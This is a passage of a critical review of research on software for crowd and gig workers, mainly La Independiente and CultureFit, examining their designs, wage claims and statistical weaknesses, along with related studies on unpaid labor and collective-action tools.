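Participants' proposals were aimed at the platforms:

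- review pay regularly and explain how much each task pays;
- set up reliable ways to report harassment, with clear guidelines on what counts;
- require clients to take a short course on equity and respect before they join;
- connect workers with successful women who can mentor them;
- reward employers who hire fairly with badges and lower fees.

As evidence for the three problems, De Los Santos and colleagues cite a study of pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a *Wired* article about the gig economy and UNESCO's worldwide figures on women researchers. Toloka's tasks have fixed prices, so a review that only compares prices would probably find nothing wrong. A review would have to compare what women and men earn per hour, counting time spent on unpaid labor, and which tasks they can get. The proposals on harassment and client training fit Upwork better, because workers there deal with clients directly.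 Neither De Los Santos and colleagues nor Martínez Pinto, who lists similar proposals, mentions a platform that has adopted any of them.

### No trial and no sign of a launch

The team divided the 2,000 questions into a training set and a test set, the usual way to measure a classifier's accuracy, but published no accuracy figure. De Los Santos and colleagues call the results of the skills search "favorable" but give no further detail. The paper's section titled "Cognitive Walkthrough" is about the policy forum, although the term normally means a usability test in which evaluators go through a program step by step as a new user would.

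They also write that registration would open in the production phase, so ordinary workers could not yet sign up for the prototype. Crowd workers had supplied ideas and data, but the paper reports no trial in which they used the finished tools, so it is unknown whether La Independiente would have saved them time or raised their pay.

De Los Santos and colleagues nevertheless judged the prototype phase a success and announced that UNAM and Northeastern would take the platform into production. That does not seem to have happened. A+ Alliance's *Incubating Feminist AI* (2025), which covers the network's work from 2021 to 2024, lists La Independiente as a prototype "conceived", while five other projects had reached a pilot. The network's project list, A+ Alliance's *Incubating Feminist AI From paper to prototype*, also lists it as a prototype, and there is no sign of a public launch since. Lack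 of money may be part of the reason. Martínez Pinto writes that organizations led by women from the Global South struggle to find money beyond seed funding, though she doesn't say that this stopped La Independiente.

### A tool for women or for everyone

Williams and colleagues concluded from the survey of 100 crowd workers that workers resisted gender-based tools and preferred gender-neutral ones, which cast doubt on the idea of a platform for women. De Los Santos and Savage worked on both projects and had the survey results by July 2023, but the La Independiente paper, published that November, doesn't discuss the results.

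However, the published answers don't quite support the conclusion. The ratings and comments are about whether gender matters in crowd work, not whether respondents would use a tool made for women. A worker may believe that Toloka treats everyone equally and still want advice from other women who fit tasks around childcare.

Care work is probably the best argument for a women's platform. Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, describes unpaid care, economic insecurity and unstable platform work as three burdens on women who label data in Latin America. But La Independiente has no feature designed for carers, such as a filter for tasks that a worker can interrupt. Help with language, profiles and unfamiliar tasks would be just as useful to men.

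A platform open to everyone, with optional groups for women, would fit the results of both surveys. The project seems to have already moved in that direction, because the companion paper presents a system for women, while the main paper mostly describes its users as Latin American crowd workers.

### Training for freelancers

Savage's more recent training work is for freelancers. *AI for Gig Workers: Essential Strategies to Transform Your Freelance Career* (2026), which she wrote with Pamela Cerdeira, a journalist, and Liliana Savage, a designer, is a guide to using generative AI at work. Millar calls the book *AI for Freelance Workers* in *How freelance workers can turn AI from a job threat*, an interview with Savage for Northeastern.

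The first half explains how AI works. Savage told Millar that the authors added this after testing the material on students, because people who don't understand AI find it harder to question and correct. The second half covers administrative work, finding clients, setting rates and expanding a business. Readers can submit exercises to earn digital badges from Northeastern. The authors also tested the course with formerly incarcerated workers, who, according to Savage, came to see themselves as "tech people". She gives no figures on whether they found work or earned more.

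Savage says the book focuses on content creation, creativity and research. It isn't a guide to data labeling, but someone in Venezuela who labels images for a few cents each could use it to move into freelancing if she reads English.

Alongside this work, Savage's group studied how freelancers learn new skills. For Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues' *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026), the group surveyed 71 freelancers on Upwork and interviewed 20 of them. One co-author works at CICESE, a research center in Ensenada, Mexico. Participants had to be proficient in English. The paper doesn't report their countries, so it's unclear whether any were workers from Latin America.

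Seventy percent of the respondents used AI tools to learn, but the figure is weak evidence about freelancers in general, because only people who had already used generative AI for learning could join the study. Respondents liked having AI break a subject into small steps that fit around their jobs. They complained that it gave a different study plan each day, recommended outdated software and invented learning resources, so they had to check everything.

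They also had trouble proving what they had learned, because clients trust certificates and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't produce one. Imteyaz and colleagues call such skills "invisible competencies". The book's badges are meant to solve this problem, but nobody has yet shown that clients take them into account.

The study also complicates the idea behind La Independiente's community. About 65 percent of the freelancers learned from peers, yet peer groups were the least popular of six learning methods, with 44 percent rating them highly. In interviews, freelancers valued advice from people whose experience they could judge, but some were reluctant to help competitors. Imteyaz and colleagues therefore suggest matching people with complementary skills. La Independiente was instead supposed to recommend women with similar expertise, who may well compete for the same jobs.

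Relying on AI may also weaken freelancers' existing skills. Respondents mentioned overreliance and declining skills 25 times, almost as often as they mentioned AI's benefits for learning. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) draws on the study to argue that AI lowers the market value of gig workers' skills, while the pressure to survive keeps them from learning anything in depth. This is a warning about a risk, as the study did not measure anyone's skills over time.

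Savage is more optimistic. She told Millar that AI creates new kinds of work, and gave the example of designers who correct errors in AI-made interfaces. Designers who learned their craft before these tools existed can do that, but it is less clear how beginners will gain the same knowledge if most of the work they can get is correcting AI's work.

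## CultureFit and other tools for finding tasks and tracking pay

*Tools for crowdworkers coding data for AI* (Savage and Garcia-Murillo, 2024) divides software for crowd workers into tools that measure wages and unpaid time, and tools that help workers develop skills and earn more. Savage's group has worked on both kinds.

### Measuring unpaid labor

In 2021, little was known about how much time crowd workers lose to unpaid labor, which Savage's papers also call invisible labor. Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021) measured it in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* for 100 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who completed 40,903 tasks in a week. The workers installed a browser plugin that recorded which Mechanical Turk page they had open and whether they were moving the mouse, scrolling, clicking or typing there. It also checked their lists of accepted tasks every 30 seconds. Time spent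 looking for tasks, writing to requesters or checking payments counted as unpaid, as did work on tasks that expired before the workers could submit them.

The researchers preferred to underestimate, partly so that nobody could dismiss them as "exaggerated activists". Earlier studies disagreed about whether breaks and reading instructions are part of paid work, so the researchers counted them as neither paid nor unpaid.

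The median worker spent 67 minutes a day on paid tasks and 33 minutes on unpaid labor, a third of the total. The median hourly wage was $3.76 for the time spent on tasks and $2.83 with the unpaid time included. Payment problems took a median of 13 minutes a day, mostly checking earnings and working on tasks that expired. Searching and watching for tasks took a median of 11 minutes, but the mean was 28 minutes, twice the mean for payment problems, so some workers spent far longer than 11 minutes on it. Those who spent the most time watching requesters' profiles went through several in turn, probably to check for new tasks.

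The study has very little data on Latin America. Of the 100 workers, 45 lived in India, 41 in the United States, five in Brazil, and apparently one each in Mexico and Venezuela. The Brazilians spent a median of 18 minutes a day on paid tasks and 75 minutes on unpaid labor. That unpaid share of 81 percent is striking, but it is based on only five people.

Existing tools didn't seem to reduce unpaid time much. The 79 workers who used them spent 37 percent of their working time unpaid, against 39 percent for the other 21. Toxtli and colleagues suggest that this is because most tools are designed to raise the pay from tasks, not to cut the unpaid time around them. The Civic A.I. Lab's page on the work of Savage's group, *Empowering Workers through AI*, now describes a version of the tracker that would also cover ride-hailing and delivery.

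### The letter to AI companies

In September 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Pramila Jayapal and six colleagues cited the study by Toxtli and colleagues in a letter to nine companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Scale AI. In the letter, which Sen. Edward Markey's office (2023) published, they wrote that "as much as a third" of data workers' time goes unpaid. That wording implies a maximum, but the figure is a median, and about half of the workers in the study lost more than a third of their time. The legislators also applied the figure to data workers in general, although it comes from one platform. For wages, they used a lower estimate by other researchers, $1.77 an hour.

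One of their questions was whether companies allow for training, messages to requesters and breaks when they estimate how long a task takes. They asked for written answers by October 11, 2023. None of the companies appears to have published its answers. That October, workers and civil society groups wrote to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, that the companies had "failed to adequately answer". TechEquity Collaborative (2023) published the letter.

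### How CultureFit works

CultureFit notifies Toloka workers about suitable tasks so that they don't have to search for them. In *A Culturally-Aware Tool for Crowdworkers* (2024), Toxtli, Curtis and Savage base the tool on chronemics, the study of how people perceive and use time. In this theory, people in monochronic cultures see time as a line divided into slots, so they do one thing at a time and keep to a schedule. People in polychronic cultures do several things at once and care more about the people they are dealing with than about the schedule. Toxtli and colleagues associate monochronic culture with the United States, Germany and Scandinavia, and polychronic culture with Latin America, Africa and South Asia. They argue that work software usually suits monochronic people and that everyone else has to adapt to it.

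The tool therefore has two modes:

- In polychronic mode, notifications can appear at any time, including while the worker is on another website or using another program. They cover tasks, emails, social media and messages from requesters and other workers.
- In monochronic mode, the worker hears about tasks only when she is on Toloka and has finished her current task. The tool favors tasks that fit her schedule and limits social notifications.

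The paper illustrates the modes with two fictional workers. Bob plans his day, and Alejandro likes to juggle work and socializing. The names come close to a stereotype, and the theory doesn't cover how much individuals within a country differ.

Both modes use the same recommender, a small neural network that runs in the browser. It estimates how likely the worker is to start or complete each available task. Its inputs are the pay per task and per batch, the task's duration, category and type, its acceptance rate, and how many tasks she has done for that requester. Each time she completes a new type of task, the software retrains the network on her computer, so the suggestions adapt to her habits.

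Toxtli and colleagues tested the recommender using mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when the right tasks are nearer the top of the list. Suppose a worker does the first and third of three suggested tasks. Precision is 1 at the first position, where one suggestion out of one was right, and 2/3 at the third, where two out of three were. The worker's score is the average of the two, 0.83, and the final score is the mean over all workers.

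| Method | Top three tasks | Top five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained after each new type of task | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Retrained every three days | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Never retrained | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| The tasks that all workers complete most often | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Retraining helps the network a lot, but a simple list of popular tasks does almost as well as the full system. The score also measures only whether a worker does the suggested tasks, so the system could suggest more badly paid work to someone who is used to accepting it.

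### The field experiment

Toxtli and colleagues recruited 126 workers on Toloka, and 55 of them, from 24 countries, completed the two-week experiment. The workers first filled in a 14-item questionnaire about multitasking, with statements such as "I have a 'one-track' mind", which the team used to classify them as monochronic or polychronic. In the first week, everyone worked as usual while a plugin recorded their tasks and earnings. In the second week, the plugin activated CultureFit for 12 monochronic and 17 polychronic workers. The other 11 monochronic and 15 polychronic workers continued without it.

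The experiment classified workers as monochronic if they preferred to finish one task before starting another and as polychronic if they liked switching between tasks, regardless of nationality. Toxtli and colleagues nevertheless describe the groups as workers "from monochronic cultures" and "from polychronic cultures". Their questionnaire asked where people lived, and they mention participants from Central and South America, but they don't say how many. The experiment therefore provides no separate result for Latin Americans and doesn't show whether Latin American workers tend to be polychronic.

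The study also can't isolate the effect of the cultural design, because CultureFit users received both the recommender and the notifications, while the control groups received neither. To test whether matching the notifications to a worker's preference matters, the researchers would have needed a group that got the same recommendations in the other mode or in a single standard form.

### What happened to wages

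Median hourly wages rose in all four groups:

| Group | First week | Second week | Gain | Gain in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polychronic, with CultureFit | $0.16 | $0.68 | $0.52 | 325% |
| Polychronic, without CultureFit | $0.39 | $1.04 | $0.65 | 167% |
| Monochronic, with CultureFit | $0.34 | $0.39 | $0.05 | 15% |
| Monochronic, without CultureFit | $0.62 | $0.69 | $0.07 | 11% |

The paper's main result is that CultureFit raised polychronic workers' wages by 258 percent, and Savage's Civic A.I. Lab still advertises a boost of "over 250%". The 258 percent figure is based on the first-week wage of $0.19 given in the paper's text. The paper's table lists that wage as $0.16, which would make the increase 325 percent.

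The choice of starting figure matters less than the comparison with polychronic workers who didn't have the tool. Their median wage rose by 65 cents, 13 cents more than the users' did, and they finished the experiment earning 36 cents an hour more than the users. CultureFit users did better only in percentage terms, because they started from a much lower wage. Percentages are the right comparison if the tool multiplies whatever a worker already earns, and the result is then encouraging. If it adds a few cents an hour, the right comparison is in dollars, and the users did slightly worse than the control group.

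Toxtli and colleagues concluded that CultureFit had raised wages without directly comparing the wage gains of users and nonusers. They tested each group separately for a change between the two weeks and found a significant change for polychronic users (p = 0.01) but not for polychronic workers in the control group (p = 0.48). But a significant change in one small group and a nonsignificant change in another don't show that the two groups differ. To test that, the researchers would have to compare individual workers' gains between the groups.

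The separate tests have problems too. Toxtli and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which is for comparing different groups of people, but the same people supplied both sets of wages. They also report a test statistic of 9 and a p-value of 0.48 for the polychronic control group, which are inconsistent. In a comparison of two sets of wages, a Kruskal-Wallis statistic of 9 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003. Either one of the reported numbers is wrong or the control group's rise was also significant.

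Mean wages barely changed among polychronic workers, going from $1.27 to $1.31 with CultureFit and from $1.76 to $1.89 without it. The median is a better guide to what an ordinary worker earned, because a few high earners can dominate a mean. Still, if most users' pay had tripled or quadrupled, the mean should have risen by more than 4 cents, unless the high earners' pay fell at the same time. For monochronic workers, the table lists the same second-week mean and standard deviation with and without the tool, which is probably a copying error.

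Saving search time is also unlikely to explain such a large increase. In the 2021 study, the median worker was paid for 67 of every 100 minutes she worked. If she eliminated all her unpaid labor, her hourly wage would rise by about half. Workers who lose more time could gain more, and Toloka may differ from Mechanical Turk. But Toxtli and colleagues don't report how long CultureFit users spent searching before and after they got the tool, or make clear whether the hourly wages they give account for unpaid time.

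The surveys directly compared users with nonusers, and users were significantly more likely to say that their schedule and their experience of working on Toloka had changed. Polychronic users also felt that they were using their strengths more than before. One participant wrote that the plugin made checking Toloka every day more appealing and led to a few extra tasks. People evidently noticed CultureFit and some liked it, although Toxtli and colleagues acknowledge that participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear.

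### Dropouts and market swings

Of the 126 recruits, 71 left before the study ended. Toxtli and colleagues say this is typical of field experiments on crowd work platforms. They also report that everyone who left did so during the first week, usually on the first day, when CultureFit had not yet sent any notifications. This timing is good evidence against the idea that the tool drove people away or that its least successful users quit. The results still apply only to workers who were willing to keep a tracking plugin installed for two weeks.

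The team also compared those who stayed with those who left, and found no significant link between leaving and time preference, region or gender. These tests are less reassuring because they cover 77 people instead of 126, and the paper doesn't explain why. The test for region also has 34 degrees of freedom, so it compared 35 places with about two people in each, which is too few for a chi-square test to be reliable.

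Wages on Toloka can also swing from one week to the next for reasons unrelated to any tool, such as a requester posting a large batch of well-paid tasks. Toxtli and colleagues say they included control groups for this reason. That was the right design, but they don't use it when they interpret the wages. They suggest that normal market fluctuations could explain the rises in the other three groups, including the 167 percent rise among polychronic workers without CultureFit. The same fluctuations could have raised the wages of polychronic workers who used CultureFit, since they were working on the same platform.

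With only 15 to 17 polychronic workers in each group, even a direct comparison might have missed a useful effect. The researchers justify the group sizes with a calculation that calls for at least nine people per group, but that calculation is for a single group with a yes-or-no outcome, and hourly wages vary far more. The researchers plan to release the experiment's data, more than two million records, which would let others run the direct comparison.

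### Tools for acting together

CultureFit helps individual workers, but Savage's group has also designed tools for workers who want to pool evidence and act together. These could appeal to the many respondents in the survey of 100 workers who wanted more contact with their peers. Savage's 2024 talk, *Unveiling AI-Driven Collective Action for a Worker Centric Future*, presents three of these tools. GigSousveillance collects data about the workplace. "Sousveillance" means that people with little power monitor those who have more. GigSense helps workers analyze their problems and think of solutions, and GigAction guides them in carrying the solutions out.

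Savage interviewed and held design sessions with workers from Upwork, Mechanical Turk and Toloka, according to Northeastern University's *Northeastern researcher creates AI tools that help gig workers solve problems* (2024). But the studies of GigSousveillance and GigSense recruited only Upwork freelancers proficient in English.

For *Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers*, the GigSousveillance paper, De Los Santos, Do and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 freelancers in the Americas, Africa and Asia, two of whom described themselves as Hispanic. They showed the freelancers mockups of an unpaid labor tracker, a board for reviewing requesters and a well-being tool, but did not test a working product. All 16 freelancers already did some monitoring, such as looking up a client online, and several read other workers' reviews. Some treated a lack of information about a client as a warning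 sign. The freelancers were more cautious about collecting data systematically, because it might break a platform's rules or a confidentiality agreement, or offend a client.

GigSense, a working system, gathers complaints from Reddit and from app reviews with one to three stars, and GPT-4 sorts them into categories such as payment, scams and customer support. Workers can look at a chart of the categories or read individual complaints, then discuss solutions and write them up together. The AI also suggests solutions, but the interface displays people's solutions more prominently.

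Imteyaz, Flores-Saviaga and Savage (2024) tested GigSense with 24 freelancers. Half used GigSense, and the other half used a copy of an older system, We Are Dynamo, in which workers post ideas and vote on them. GigSense users finished in a median of 170 seconds, compared with 779 for the other group. They also identified a median of 10 problems and proposed a median of 10 solutions, compared with 6 of each for the other group.

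Listing ten problems and ten solutions in under three minutes leaves about 17 seconds for each pair. The participants probably took much of their text from the AI's summaries and suggestions, so the experiment partly measured how quickly GPT-4 can write. Raters considered the GigSense group's solutions more feasible. Imteyaz and colleagues call the difference significant, but they report a p-value of 0.248, which is not significant by any usual standard.

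The paper doesn't report the participants' countries, and only one of the 24, a member of the control group, listed data labeling as a field of work. Participants did the exercises separately, at times they chose. Whether workers who use GigSense would negotiate with a platform or organize a campaign together remains untested.
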